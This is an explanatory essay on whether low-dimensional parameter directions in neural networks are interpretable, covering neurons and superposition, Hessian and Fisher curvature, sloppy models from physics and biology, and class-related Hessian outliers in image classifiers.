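# Whether low-dimensional parameter directions are interpretable in neural networks

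## Neurons, parameter directions and the tests an internal unit must pass

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody decides what any particular weight does. Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's parameters and the intermediate values they produce, and of how both relate to behaviour. For this, researchers need a unit of description larger than one weight and smaller than the whole network.

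One candidate is the parameter direction, a fixed combination of changes to many parameters at once. Scientists who fit large models in physics and biology found that predictions often depend strongly on a few such combinations and hardly at all on the rest. Trained neural networks behave similarly. Whether the few combinations that matter also mean anything is a separate question. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and hope for a physics of training alongside it. Interpreting parameter directions applies a tool from physics to a question that, in their comparison, belongs to biology.

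### Why single neurons disappoint

The obvious unit to interpret is the neuron. In a language model, neurons sit in blocks called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. Each neuron combines its inputs using its weights, applies a nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model with roughly two billion parameters. Interpreting them would be long but simple work if each stood for one concept. In the ideal case Barez and colleagues describe, a neuron is strongly active on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering its activation moves the model's output towards or away from blue-related ideas.

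Some neurons do behave like this, but they seem to be rare in large language models, as Elhage and colleagues observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). More often researchers find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that is active on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Early studies of image models also found both kinds of neuron. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) quotes one that found neurons for single concepts alongside neurons for "strange mixtures of ideas". Researchers have suspected that concepts spread over many neurons since at least 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton worked on distributed representations.

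The leading explanation is superposition: the storage of more features than a layer has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions. (A feature is whatever pattern in the intermediate values stands for one concept.) With more features than neurons, they can't each have a neuron to themselves. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in a space of two dimensions. One way to fit them in is to draw three arrows of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the others:

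- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first coordinate is the first neuron, and all three colours affect it. The dot product of the activations with the red arrow gives a readout of how much red is present, and the other colours are read the same way. When only red is on, the readout is 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue. A ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings. When red and green are on together, both of their readouts are 0.5 instead of 1 because the features interfere.

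The scheme therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features, in one case five features in two dimensions, and varied the sparsity. When features were sparse, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, which produced polysemantic neurons.

Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

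The case against neurons has also weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They scored each neuron by its contribution to that preference, kept the highest-scoring ones and set the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the output of the MLP, after a weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. The sets needed there are about 100 times larger.

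Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse learned approximations of an MLP. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder over the full range of activations. In a test on specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the intended phrase for 75.6% of the phrases, and the best neuron for close to none. So a small set of neurons can support a behaviour even though the individual neurons have no single meaning across their range. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) follows this up by searching for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

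### Directions in activations and directions in weights

Most of the field responded to polysemantic neurons by looking for activation directions, which are combinations of neuron outputs in one layer. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of the network being studied. It turns a list of activations h into a much longer list z (eight times as long in Arora and colleagues' autoencoders) and rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions, h ≈ Dz. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt h and the total size of the entries of z, which pushes most entries to zero. Each column of D is a candidate feature, and a researcher or another language model looks for a theme in the texts that activate it. Many of these features are clearer than single neurons, but they have their own faults, which Barez and colleagues list at length. Retraining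 with a different random seed often recovers fewer than half of the features. A general feature can also fail to activate where a more specific one does. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate "short" feature is active there.

An activation direction belongs to one layer and has a value on every input, which researchers can read while the network runs. A parameter direction specifies a change to the weights across all the layers, such as raising one by 0.01 and lowering another by 0.003. It has one component for every weight, or two billion for Gemma-2-2B. The network doesn't compute a value for it while running, so researchers have to use a perturbation test to learn what it does. They move the parameters along the direction and check which inputs the network's predictions change on.

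Let f(x) be the network's output on input x, and let v be a direction in the space of its weights. Moving the weights a small step of size ε along v changes the output by about ε times the dot product of v with the gradient of f(x), which lists the slope of the output with respect to each weight. This dot product differs from input to input, so it can be used for a direction as activation is used for a neuron.

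A single parameter direction can cover a computation that starts in an early layer and ends in a late one. But it is hard to tell from the weights what a network computes, because many different parameter settings can give the same function or the same loss. This is called degeneracy. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attention head, the part of a language model that moves information between words. Two of the head's weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so many different pairs of matrices give exactly the same head.

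### Gradient, Hessian and Fisher information matrix

Write θ for the full list of N parameters and L(θ) for the loss, the average error on a dataset. The gradient of the loss is a list of N slopes, one per parameter. At a minimum all the slopes are zero, so the gradient can't tell a change that would ruin the network from one that would do nothing. For that one needs the Hessian H, the N × N matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for parameter i changes as parameter j moves. For a small change δ away from a minimum,

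L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δᵀHδ is a single number: multiply the matrix by δ, then take the dot product of the result with δ.

An eigenvector of H is a direction v that H stretches without turning, so Hv = λv, where the stretching factor λ is the eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, it has N eigenvectors at right angles to one another. A step of length t along an eigenvector raises the loss by about ½λt², so the eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction.

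The Hessian concerns the loss. The Fisher information matrix F concerns the model's predictions. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a change in the parameters shifts those probabilities. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p || q): the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p, which is zero only if the two distributions agree. For a small change δ,

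KL(p_θ || p_(θ+δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

*A Unified Perspective on Natural Gradient Variational Inference with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) gives the expansion term by term. The constant term is zero because the two distributions are identical at δ = 0. The linear term contains the average gradient of log p under p, which is always zero because probabilities sum to one for any parameters. This leaves the quadratic term, in which F is the average of ggᵀ and g is the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the parameters. The average is over inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the model's predictions, so it does not use the correct answers in the dataset.

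How close F is to H depends on the loss. When the loss is the negative log probability of the right answer, F is the Hessian one would get if the answers came from the model's predictions instead of the data (Martens, 2014, *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*). The chain rule splits H into two parts. The Gauss–Newton part is JᵀAJ averaged over the data, where J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters and A is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The other part comes from the curvature of the network function, weighted by how far its outputs are from the targets.

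Kunstner and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, prove that F equals the Gauss–Newton part whenever the outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family. This condition covers the two most common cases: squared error, read as Gaussian noise of fixed size, and the usual language-model loss, in which a softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the same reason for the equality: A then doesn't depend on the answer y, so it makes no difference whether y comes from the data or from the model. When the network fits its data closely, the other part of H is small, so the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are nearly equal.

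For Gemma-2-2B, either matrix would have about 4 × 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers work with approximations. Many papers also use the "empirical Fisher", which uses the dataset's answers instead of samples from the model. Martens found it considerably less useful as a measure of curvature, so it matters which version a paper used.

### Stiff and sloppy directions in a model with two parameters

A stiff direction is a parameter direction with a large eigenvalue, along which small changes strongly alter predictions, while a sloppy direction has a small eigenvalue, and even large changes along it barely alter them. Both terms come from the literature on fitted scientific models; papers on the Hessian of neural networks use the terms "sharp" and "flat". *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) notes that no well-defined boundary separates stiff from sloppy directions.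 *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) gives a rule of thumb for whole models, calling a model sloppy when its smallest eigenvalue is less than about a thousandth of its largest.

Not every model has this structure. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) uses fitting a plane to data as its counterexample, because the eigenvalues are all about the same size. This example also helps show where stiffness comes from, because one can add stiffness by changing only the data.

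Take the model y = a·x₁ + b·x₂. Let both inputs have mean zero and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.99. The loss is half the mean squared error. If a and b move away from their best values by Δa and Δb, the prediction changes by Δa·x₁ + Δb·x₂, and the loss rises by half the average square of that:

½(Δa² + 2 × 0.99 × Δa·Δb + Δb²).

The Hessian is therefore [[1, 0.99], [0.99, 1]]. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (1.99, 1.99), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.99. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.01, −0.01), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian.

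In numbers, raising both a and b by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.0199. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 raises it by 0.0001, which is 199 times less. The explanation is simple: x₁ and x₂ are nearly the same number, so the prediction is close to (a + b)·x₁. The data pin down the sum a + b, which is the stiff combination, and leave the difference a − b, the sloppy one, almost free. (The ratio of the eigenvalues is 0.005, so by the rule of thumb even this model doesn't count as sloppy.)

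With uncorrelated inputs, the Hessian would be [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and no direction would be stiffer than another, so the stiffness here depends on the inputs as much as on the model. Each eigenvector also combines a and b, so if x₁ and x₂ were the two concepts a researcher cared about, the eigenvectors would blend them.

### Four tests for a proposed unit

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis, because promising results at one level don't show that the network is organised at that level. Barez and colleagues complain that methods use incompatible measures and often lack simple baselines. They propose judging every method on attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. For parameter directions, these concerns amount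 to four tests.

A unit should be readable, meaning that the inputs it affects share a theme. To check this for a parameter direction, one ranks inputs by how much their predictions change in a perturbation test and looks for what the top inputs have in common. People can find themes in almost any list, so the same readers should also judge lists from random directions of the same length, without knowing which lists are which. They should also look further down each list, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's top inputs can share a theme while lower-ranked ones are mixed.

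A unit should also be selective, which means that perturbing it changes the network's output on those inputs and few others. Barez and colleagues measure this by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If a step along some direction shifts the target by 2 units and each of 20 controls by 0.1, the score is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5, even though the target moved twenty times as far as any control. With only five controls, the score would be 0.8. A selectivity score therefore means little without the list of controls. The size of the step also matters, because the quadratic formulas above hold only for small changes. Even a clear effect doesn't show what the unit computes. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which later parts of a network partly compensated for a removed component.

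The unit must also be stable across random seeds, data samples and coordinates. Learned features in general have difficulty meeting this requirement. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with about 32,000 features in one experiment and found that some 9,800 features had a close match in a second training run, of which 7,600 were near-copies of single neurons. Eigenvectors are especially unstable when two eigenvalues are almost equal, because a slight change in the data can then rotate the eigenvectors a long way within the plane they span, even though the plane hardly moves. Hu and colleagues report something similar for sparse autoencoders, where individual features may change between runs although the subspaces they occupy reproduce. In such cases the subspace is a better candidate for the unit than any single direction in it. Stability across coordinates is required because merely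 measuring a parameter in different units can change the eigenvectors.

Finally, a few units should be sufficient to reproduce the behaviour on an input. The 200 neurons found by Arora and colleagues come close to passing this test for subject-verb agreement. This is unusual, because the circuits researchers find typically account for 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues. The test is harder to apply to eigenvectors. Researchers can switch off a neuron, but an eigenvector is a change to the weights, so to remove it they must choose which weights to return to.

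Low dimension alone is not enough to pass any of these tests, as the two-parameter model shows. The direction a + b accounts for 99.5% of the total curvature, so the model is nearly one-dimensional. But a step along a + b changes the prediction on almost every input, so the direction is not selective and the inputs it affects share no readable theme. In a dataset where the correlation is −0.99, the stiff combination is a − b instead. On the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the prediction is a − b, so a + b has no influence on it. Such inputs are rare in the original dataset, so an average over the data gives them almost no weight.

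## Models in physics and biology: stiff and sloppy parameter combinations

The idea of sloppy models comes from attempts to simulate living cells. In 2003 Kevin Brown and James Sethna asked how to make predictions from models with many poorly known parameters. A standard example is a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors, which has 48 parameters, many of them reaction rates. Researchers fitted it to 68 data points. The fit left individual parameters very uncertain, but the model still gave usable predictions about experiments nobody had done.

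A sum of decaying exponentials with unknown rates causes the same trouble without any biology. With two of them, the model is

y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t).

Suppose the true rates are 1 and 1.2. Replacing both with 1.1 changes y, which starts at 2, by less than 0.005 at any time. Raising both by 0.1 lowers y by 0.064 at t = 1. The data therefore determine the sum of the rates well and their difference poorly, much like a + b and a − b in the two-parameter model above. Here this happens because the two terms are similar functions of time, so a change in one can offset a change in the other, and not because anyone built a correlation into the inputs.

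In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined seventeen models, the growth-factor model and sixteen others from the literature, and found that every one was sloppy. The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each parameter combination mattered less than the one before by a roughly constant factor. In the growth-factor model and two others that *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* plots, the eigenvalues span a factor of more than a million. Sensitivity is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so these models are over a thousand times more sensitive in some directions than in others. Physicists found similar spectra in models of interatomic forces, particle accelerators and insect flight, and researchers later found them in trained neural networks.

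The two-parameter model shows why predictions can stay accurate when individual parameters are uncertain. With 100 measurements and noise of variance 1, the fit leaves a and b each uncertain by about 0.7 but their sum by only 0.1. Separate measurements of a and b would each have to be accurate to within 0.07 to determine the sum equally well. Gutenkunst and colleagues therefore argued that biologists should fit parameters collectively instead of measuring them one at a time.

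### The model manifold

Eigenvalues describe a model near one parameter setting. To describe the whole model, researchers look at all the predictions it can make. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues) uses the two exponentials as its example. Evaluating y at three times gives three numbers for each choice of θ₁ and θ₂, and these numbers define a point in three-dimensional space. The points form a curved surface called the model manifold. The parameters are coordinates on this surface, like latitude and longitude on a globe.

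The surface has an edge where θ₂ goes to infinity, which makes the second exponential vanish and leaves one rate. It has another where θ₁ = θ₂. The surface folds back on itself there because swapping the rates doesn't change the predictions. Each edge is a curve whose points are the predictions of a simpler model with one parameter.

Distance on the manifold measures how easily one could tell two sets of predictions apart using data. For Gaussian noise of fixed size, it is ordinary distance divided by the size of the noise. The Fisher matrix gives this distance for small steps. For longer steps, researchers follow a geodesic, the nearest thing to a straight line on a curved surface. The geodesic's length from edge to edge is the manifold's width in that direction. In sloppy models the widths fall geometrically, as in 100, 10, 1, 0.1. Researchers call this shape a hyperribbon because a ribbon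 is also long, much less wide and very thin. If the manifold is narrower than the noise in some direction, data can't distinguish predictions along it, however far the parameters move.

Smoothness explains much of this. If a model predicts a smooth curve over time, fixing the curve's value at a few moments leaves it little room to vary between them. Fixing it at each additional moment shrinks the remaining variation by a roughly constant factor. Quinn and colleagues review proofs of this for a wide class of least-squares models. The argument uses only the smoothness of the predictions, so the predictions of a model with the wrong biology would also form a ribbon.

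### What the stiff combinations meant to scientists

In physics, the stiff combinations sometimes turned out to be quantities that already had names. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* describes a model of particles that hop at random between nearby sites, with a separate parameter for each kind of hop. All the hop parameters affect where the particles are after one time step, but after many steps only three combinations remain stiff: the number of particles, their average velocity and the diffusion constant. These are the parameters of the diffusion equation, which physicists had long known. In a model of magnetism, the stiff directions matched the combinations that are relevant at long distances according to an established theory, the renormalization group.

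The diffusion case also shows that a direction can involve every parameter and still be interpretable. If particles hop up to three sites either way, the average velocity weights the hop probabilities by −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. With no average drift, the diffusion constant weights them by 9, 4, 1, 1, 4 and 9. A physicist would recognise these weights as the hop displacements and their squares.

Biologists had no such theory to compare with. In the growth-factor model, the eigenvectors are complicated mixtures of the named parameters, and *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* reports that very few single parameters are sloppy directions by themselves. This is expected, because the definition of an eigenvector does not favour directions with few parameters. If twenty reaction rates affect a measured protein in similar ways, the stiff eigenvector will contain all twenty.

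### Readable models from limits

Transtrum and Qiu's manifold boundary approximation method, published in 2014, gets around this by looking for the edges of the manifold. A standard formula for the speed of an enzyme reaction, also used in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, is enough to show the steps. With the amount of enzyme held fixed,

v = kA / (K + A),

where A is the concentration of the starting material, k is a rate and K is the concentration at which the reaction runs at half its maximum speed. Let k = 10 and K = 9, and suppose one measures v at A = 0.5 and A = 1, with noise of variance 1. The model predicts 0.526 and 1.

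1. Find the sloppiest direction. Using log k and log K as parameters, the Fisher matrix is [[1.277, −1.162], [−1.162, 1.059]]. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0.00027, almost 9,000 times smaller than the other, and the eigenvector is (0.67, 0.74). Raising k and K together therefore hardly changes v.
2. Follow a geodesic in that direction to the edge. Along the way k and K grow without limit, the direction turns towards (0.71, 0.71), and the smallest eigenvalue falls to zero. The edge is only 0.024 away.
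3. Take the limit in the formula. When K is far larger than A, K + A is practically K, so v = φA with φ = k/K. One parameter has replaced two.
4. Fit the new model to the old one. The best value of φ is 1.01, which gives 0.505 and 1.01 instead of 0.526 and 1.

An eigenvector defines a line, so a geodesic can start in either direction along it. The geodesic in the other direction ends at K = 0, where v = k at every concentration, but this edge is 0.35 away, about fifteen times as far as the first. *Model Boundary Approximation Method as a Unifying Framework for Balanced Truncation* (2019) makes the general point that each edge gives a different simplified model.

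In the growth-factor model, the first sloppy direction was a mixture of parameters that nobody could interpret or remove. It turned into a simple limit along the geodesic, in which one reaction rate and one constant like K became infinite while their ratio stayed finite. Repeating the procedure reduced the model from 29 differential equations with 48 parameters to 6 equations with 12. The smaller model fits the same data, makes the same predictions and is no longer sloppy. One of its parameters is a product of four original parameters divided by a product of three others.

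The interpretable combinations thus come from the limits, and the eigenvector is only a starting point. *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models* (2016) studies several classes of model and finds that skilled modellers had often already been using the boundaries without recognizing them as boundaries. Other groups have applied the method to ion channels in *Ion channel model reduction using manifold boundaries*, fitting the parameters to their own experimental data.

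Two conditions limit how far this success carries over to neural networks. First, researchers must decide beforehand which behaviours the small model should preserve, as *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* (2015) stresses, so the surviving parameters depend on that choice. Second, chemists can interpret φ = k/K because they already know what k and K mean. A network's weights have no such established meanings, so a ratio of weights would still need an interpretation.

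### The objection from coordinates

Eigenvalues and eigenvectors depend on how one writes down the parameters. In the two-parameter model y = a·x₁ + b·x₂, the Hessian was [[1, 0.99], [0.99, 1]] and the stiff direction was a + b. Now measure b in units ten times larger, so that b = 10b′. The model makes the same predictions, but the Hessian becomes

[[1, 9.9], [9.9, 100]].

Its eigenvalues are 100.98 and 0.0197. The stiff eigenvector is proportional to (0.099, 1), which is within 6 degrees of b′ alone. The choice of units has turned a combination of parameters into almost a single parameter. The ratio of the smallest eigenvalue to the largest has also fallen from 0.005 to 0.0002, so the model now counts as sloppy by the earlier rule of thumb.

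The sloppy eigenvector barely changes with the units. It is proportional to (1, −0.099), and since one unit of b′ is ten units of b, this means raising a by 1 and lowering b by 0.99. A direction with no effect on the predictions has no effect in any units, and the sloppy direction has almost none. The stiff eigenvector must be perpendicular to the sloppy one, and which directions are perpendicular depends on the units. Claims about which directions have little effect on a network's predictions are therefore less vulnerable to this objection than claims about its stiffest directions.

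A more extreme case is fitting polynomials to data between 0 and 1, which Freeborn (2023) discusses in *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science*. For θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x², with x spread evenly over that range, the Fisher matrix has eigenvalues of about 1.4, 0.12 and 0.003. If the same curves are written as sums of suitably scaled Legendre polynomials, which are uncorrelated over the range, all three eigenvalues are 1 and no direction is stiffer than another.

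Biologists avoid the simplest version of the problem, dependence on units, by taking logarithms of the parameters. If b = 10b′, then log b = log 10 + log b′, so the change of units only adds a constant, and derivatives with respect to the logarithm stay the same. This works for reaction rates because they are positive. A network's weights can be negative or zero, so we can't take logarithms of them in the same way.

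Networks also have a similar freedom built in. A ReLU neuron with input weight w and output weight v contributes v·ReLU(wx) to the output. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so one can multiply w by α and divide v by α without changing the network's output on any input. For positive w and positive inputs with an average square of 1, the derivatives are vx and wx, and the Fisher matrix for squared error is

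[[v², vw], [vw, w²]].

At w = v = 1 the stiff eigenvector is (1, 1), an equal mixture of both weights. At w = 10 and v = 0.1 it is (0.1, 10), almost entirely the output weight. The weights differ between these two points, with no change of units, but the function is the same. In a wide layer, one could rescale any neuron that is active on some inputs by a large enough α to make its output weight dominate the top eigenvector of the whole network.

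One reply is to rely on the manifold instead of the matrix. The manifold consists of predictions, so changing units or rescaling a neuron can't alter its widths or edges. This makes low dimensionality a property of the model. But Freeborn points out that the widths are measured in units of the noise in the data, so in one sense they still reflect how much scientists know. The widths also leave a gap for interpretability, because they describe how varied the predictions can be but don't pick out a direction in weight space. The boundary method still takes its starting direction from an eigenvector in someone's chosen coordinates.

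Another reply fixes the coordinates by asking what one can do to the system. Chvykov and Hoel (2020), in *Causal Geometry*, put two measures of distance on the parameters. The usual Fisher matrix g measures how much a change alters the outcome. A second matrix h measures how precisely an experimenter can make the change. Both transform in the same way under new coordinates, so the eigenvalues of h⁻¹g stay the same. In the two-parameter model, suppose one can set a and b with equal precision, so that h is the identity. In terms of b′, h becomes [[1, 0], [0, 100]], and

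h⁻¹g = [[1, 9.9], [0.099, 1]].

The eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01 again, and the stiff eigenvector is a = 10b′, which is the old direction (1, 1).

Chvykov and Hoel accept that the answer now depends on the experimenter's tools. In their example, a mixed population of two bacterial species is treated with two antibiotics, and the experimenter can count only the total. This total follows the two-exponential formula, with a death rate for each species. If each antibiotic acts mostly on one species, the best description is one uniform population early on, then two separate species, then a pair of competitors whose death rates add up to a constant. If both antibiotics affect both species, it is never best to describe the population as two separate species.

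Chvykov and Hoel also point out that the usual analysis implicitly takes h to be the identity, which means that every parameter can be set with equal precision. Anyone who computes eigenvectors of a network's Hessian in its raw weights makes the same assumption. This assumption is odd for the rescaled neuron, where an error of 0.01 is 0.1% of one weight and 10% of the other. In a laboratory, the limited set of available drugs determines h, but a researcher can edit any weight in a network to any precision and so has to justify the choice of h by argument.

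### Disputes over identifiability and explanation

*Sloppy models can be identifiable* (by Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto) argues that a parameter can be measurable even if large changes to it barely affect the model's predictions. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine its value, at least among nearby values. The paper tests six models regarded as sloppy, including the growth-factor network, and finds all six structurally identifiable. In the two-parameter model, 100 measurements give a standard error of 1.4 for a − b, and 10,000 measurements reduce it to 0.14. A small eigenvalue means that more measurements are needed, and measurement is impossible only when the eigenvalue is exactly zero, as it is for the ReLU rescaling.

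White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, replied that a model can stop fitting when more data are collected to pin down its sloppy parameters. Every model omits some details, and which ones it can safely omit depends on the experiment. The omitted details may matter in the experiments chosen to pin down those parameters. The two groups can both be right, because White and colleagues don't share Chis and colleagues' assumption that the model is correct. Jagadeesan, Raman and Tangirala (2023), in *Sloppiness*, wrote that some critical questions about the concept remained unanswered.

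*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* proposes that sloppiness is why people can understand the universe at all, because simple theories work whenever only a few parameter combinations matter. This is the programme's largest claim, and Freeborn thinks it explains the success of science only in part. In his view, it replaces the question of why simple theories succeed with that of why so many systems are sloppy, and he finds only promising hints of an answer. He also argues that it justifies only a minimal belief in the truth of such theories, because mistakes about the sloppy parameters have little effect on a simple model of a sloppy system, but a rival theory that nobody has thought of yet could still replace it.

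### Formulas from Fisher geometry

In *The Degeneracy Distillery* (2026), Makinen, Bartlett and colleagues automated the search for readable parameter combinations. One group of neural networks uses simulations to estimate the Fisher matrix throughout parameter space. Another learns new coordinates in which that matrix is as close as possible to the identity. A program then searches for short formulas that approximate the new coordinates.

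The test problems had known answers. In a model of epidemics with infection rate β and recovery rate γ, epidemiologists use the ratio R₀ = β/γ, the number of people one infected person infects on average. The method returned 0.64β/(1.41γ − 0.72) + 0.54, which is a ratio of the two rates apart from the added constants. For the bending of light by matter in the universe, it found a formula close to the combination cosmologists already use. For a detailed simulation of merging black holes, it returned combinations based on the total mass rather than the standard "chirp mass", and these gave better-calibrated estimates.

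The method was less successful for an electric heater, whose temperature depends on voltage V and current I only through the power V·I. It correctly found that one combination matters and one doesn't, but its formula for the one that matters was a multiple of V + I plus a constant. Settings of (1, 2) and (1.5, 1.5) have the same sum, but their powers are 2 and 2.25. The formula is readable and roughly right over the tested range, but it would mislead anyone who thought it described the mechanism.

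Makinen and colleagues expect difficulties above roughly 100 parameters and say that an invertible change of coordinates can't resolve exact degeneracies. Neural networks have millions or billions of weights, and ReLU rescaling gives an exact degeneracy for every hidden neuron.

In *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026), Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues question looking for removable parts only among sloppy directions. They simplify formulas that a program has fitted to data, and they separate how sensitive a parameter is from how close it is to a value that would simplify the formula, such as zero. For a single parameter with estimate c and Fisher information I, the squared distance to zero is c²I. A very stiff parameter with I = 1,000,000 and an estimate of 0.002 has a squared distance of 4, which is below their threshold of 16, so it is a candidate for removal.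 A sloppy parameter with I = 1 and an estimate of 10 has a squared distance of 100, so it stays. Their procedure then refits the shorter formula and keeps it only if its predictions on held-out data remain about as good. They consider the boundary method too slow and too dependent on case-by-case work for large collections of formulas.

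## Image classifiers: the sharpest Hessian directions and the classes they separate

An image classifier assigns each image to one of C classes, such as the ten digits. Most eigenvalues of its Hessian lie in a dense group near zero, called the bulk, but a few lie far above it. The number of these outliers is often close to C, which suggests that their eigenvectors, the stiffest directions, separate the classes.

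### Counting the outliers

In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues used networks small enough for the Hessian's eigenvalues to be calculated exactly. Each network had 100 inputs, two layers of 30 neurons and one output per class, for a total of 4,022 to 5,510 parameters. The data were points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 random clusters, with one cluster per class. In the spectrum they plot, the number of eigenvalues above the gap equals the number of classes. They also trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, increasing the number of hidden neurons from 10 to 70. The large eigenvalues stayed about the same, so the extra parameters only enlarged the bulk.

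The match between the number of outliers and the number of classes is less exact in their appendix, where they compare three rules for separating outliers from bulk. For one network with 20 classes, cutting at the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues gives 4 outliers, while cutting at the largest ratio gives 21. With tanh instead of ReLU as the nonlinear function, the largest-gap rule gives 2 or 3 outliers for anything from 2 to 20 classes.

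Later work found the same pattern in networks with millions of parameters. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, describes it in more detail. With C classes, the spectrum has one eigenvalue above all the others, then C − 1 large ones, then about C(C − 1) smaller ones, then the main bulk. For ten classes, the first three groups have 1, 9 and 90 members. Papyan traces each of these groups to an average of gradients. The top eigenvalue comes from the average over all the data, and the second group from the averages for each class. The third group comes from averages for pairs of classes, such as the gradients that images of cats would have if their label were "dog". He tests this with a knockout, subtracting the matrix built from one set of averages and checking whether the matching eigenvalues disappear from the spectrum. They do, which is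 better evidence than the number of eigenvalues in each group, since that could match by coincidence. His earlier paper, *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019), had already traced the outliers to how the class scores depend on the parameters.

In *Hessian Surgery*, Vigna and Bontemps (2026) fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network with 23.6 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The eight largest Hessian eigenvalues ran from 829 down to 20.5, the ninth was about zero, and the median in the bulk was 0.013. They still count C − 1 = 9 outliers, where C is the number of classes, and explain the ninth as the direction of the overall average gradient, which they expect to give the smallest outlier. Papyan's 2020 paper assigns that average to the largest outlier instead. Vigna and Bontemps estimated the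 curvature from only 128 images, and the estimate was noisy enough to produce a tenth eigenvalue of −1.1, so their data can't reliably distinguish eight outliers from nine.

### Why about C − 1 directions stand out

Let p be the softmax probabilities that a classifier computes from its C class scores. The Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian is then

G = E[Jᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)J],

where the rows of J are the gradients of the scores, diag p has the probabilities on its diagonal and E is the average over inputs. The bound on the number of outliers follows in three steps.

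1. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The middle matrix therefore sends the vector (1, 1, …, 1) to zero: diag p gives p, ppᵀ also gives p, and the two cancel. Its rank is at most C − 1.
2. Suppose the gradient of each class score is the same vector for all inputs. Then J is constant and comes out of the average, so G = JᵀE[diag p − ppᵀ]J.
3. The averaged middle matrix still sends (1, 1, …, 1) to zero. G therefore has at most C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, however many parameters the network has.

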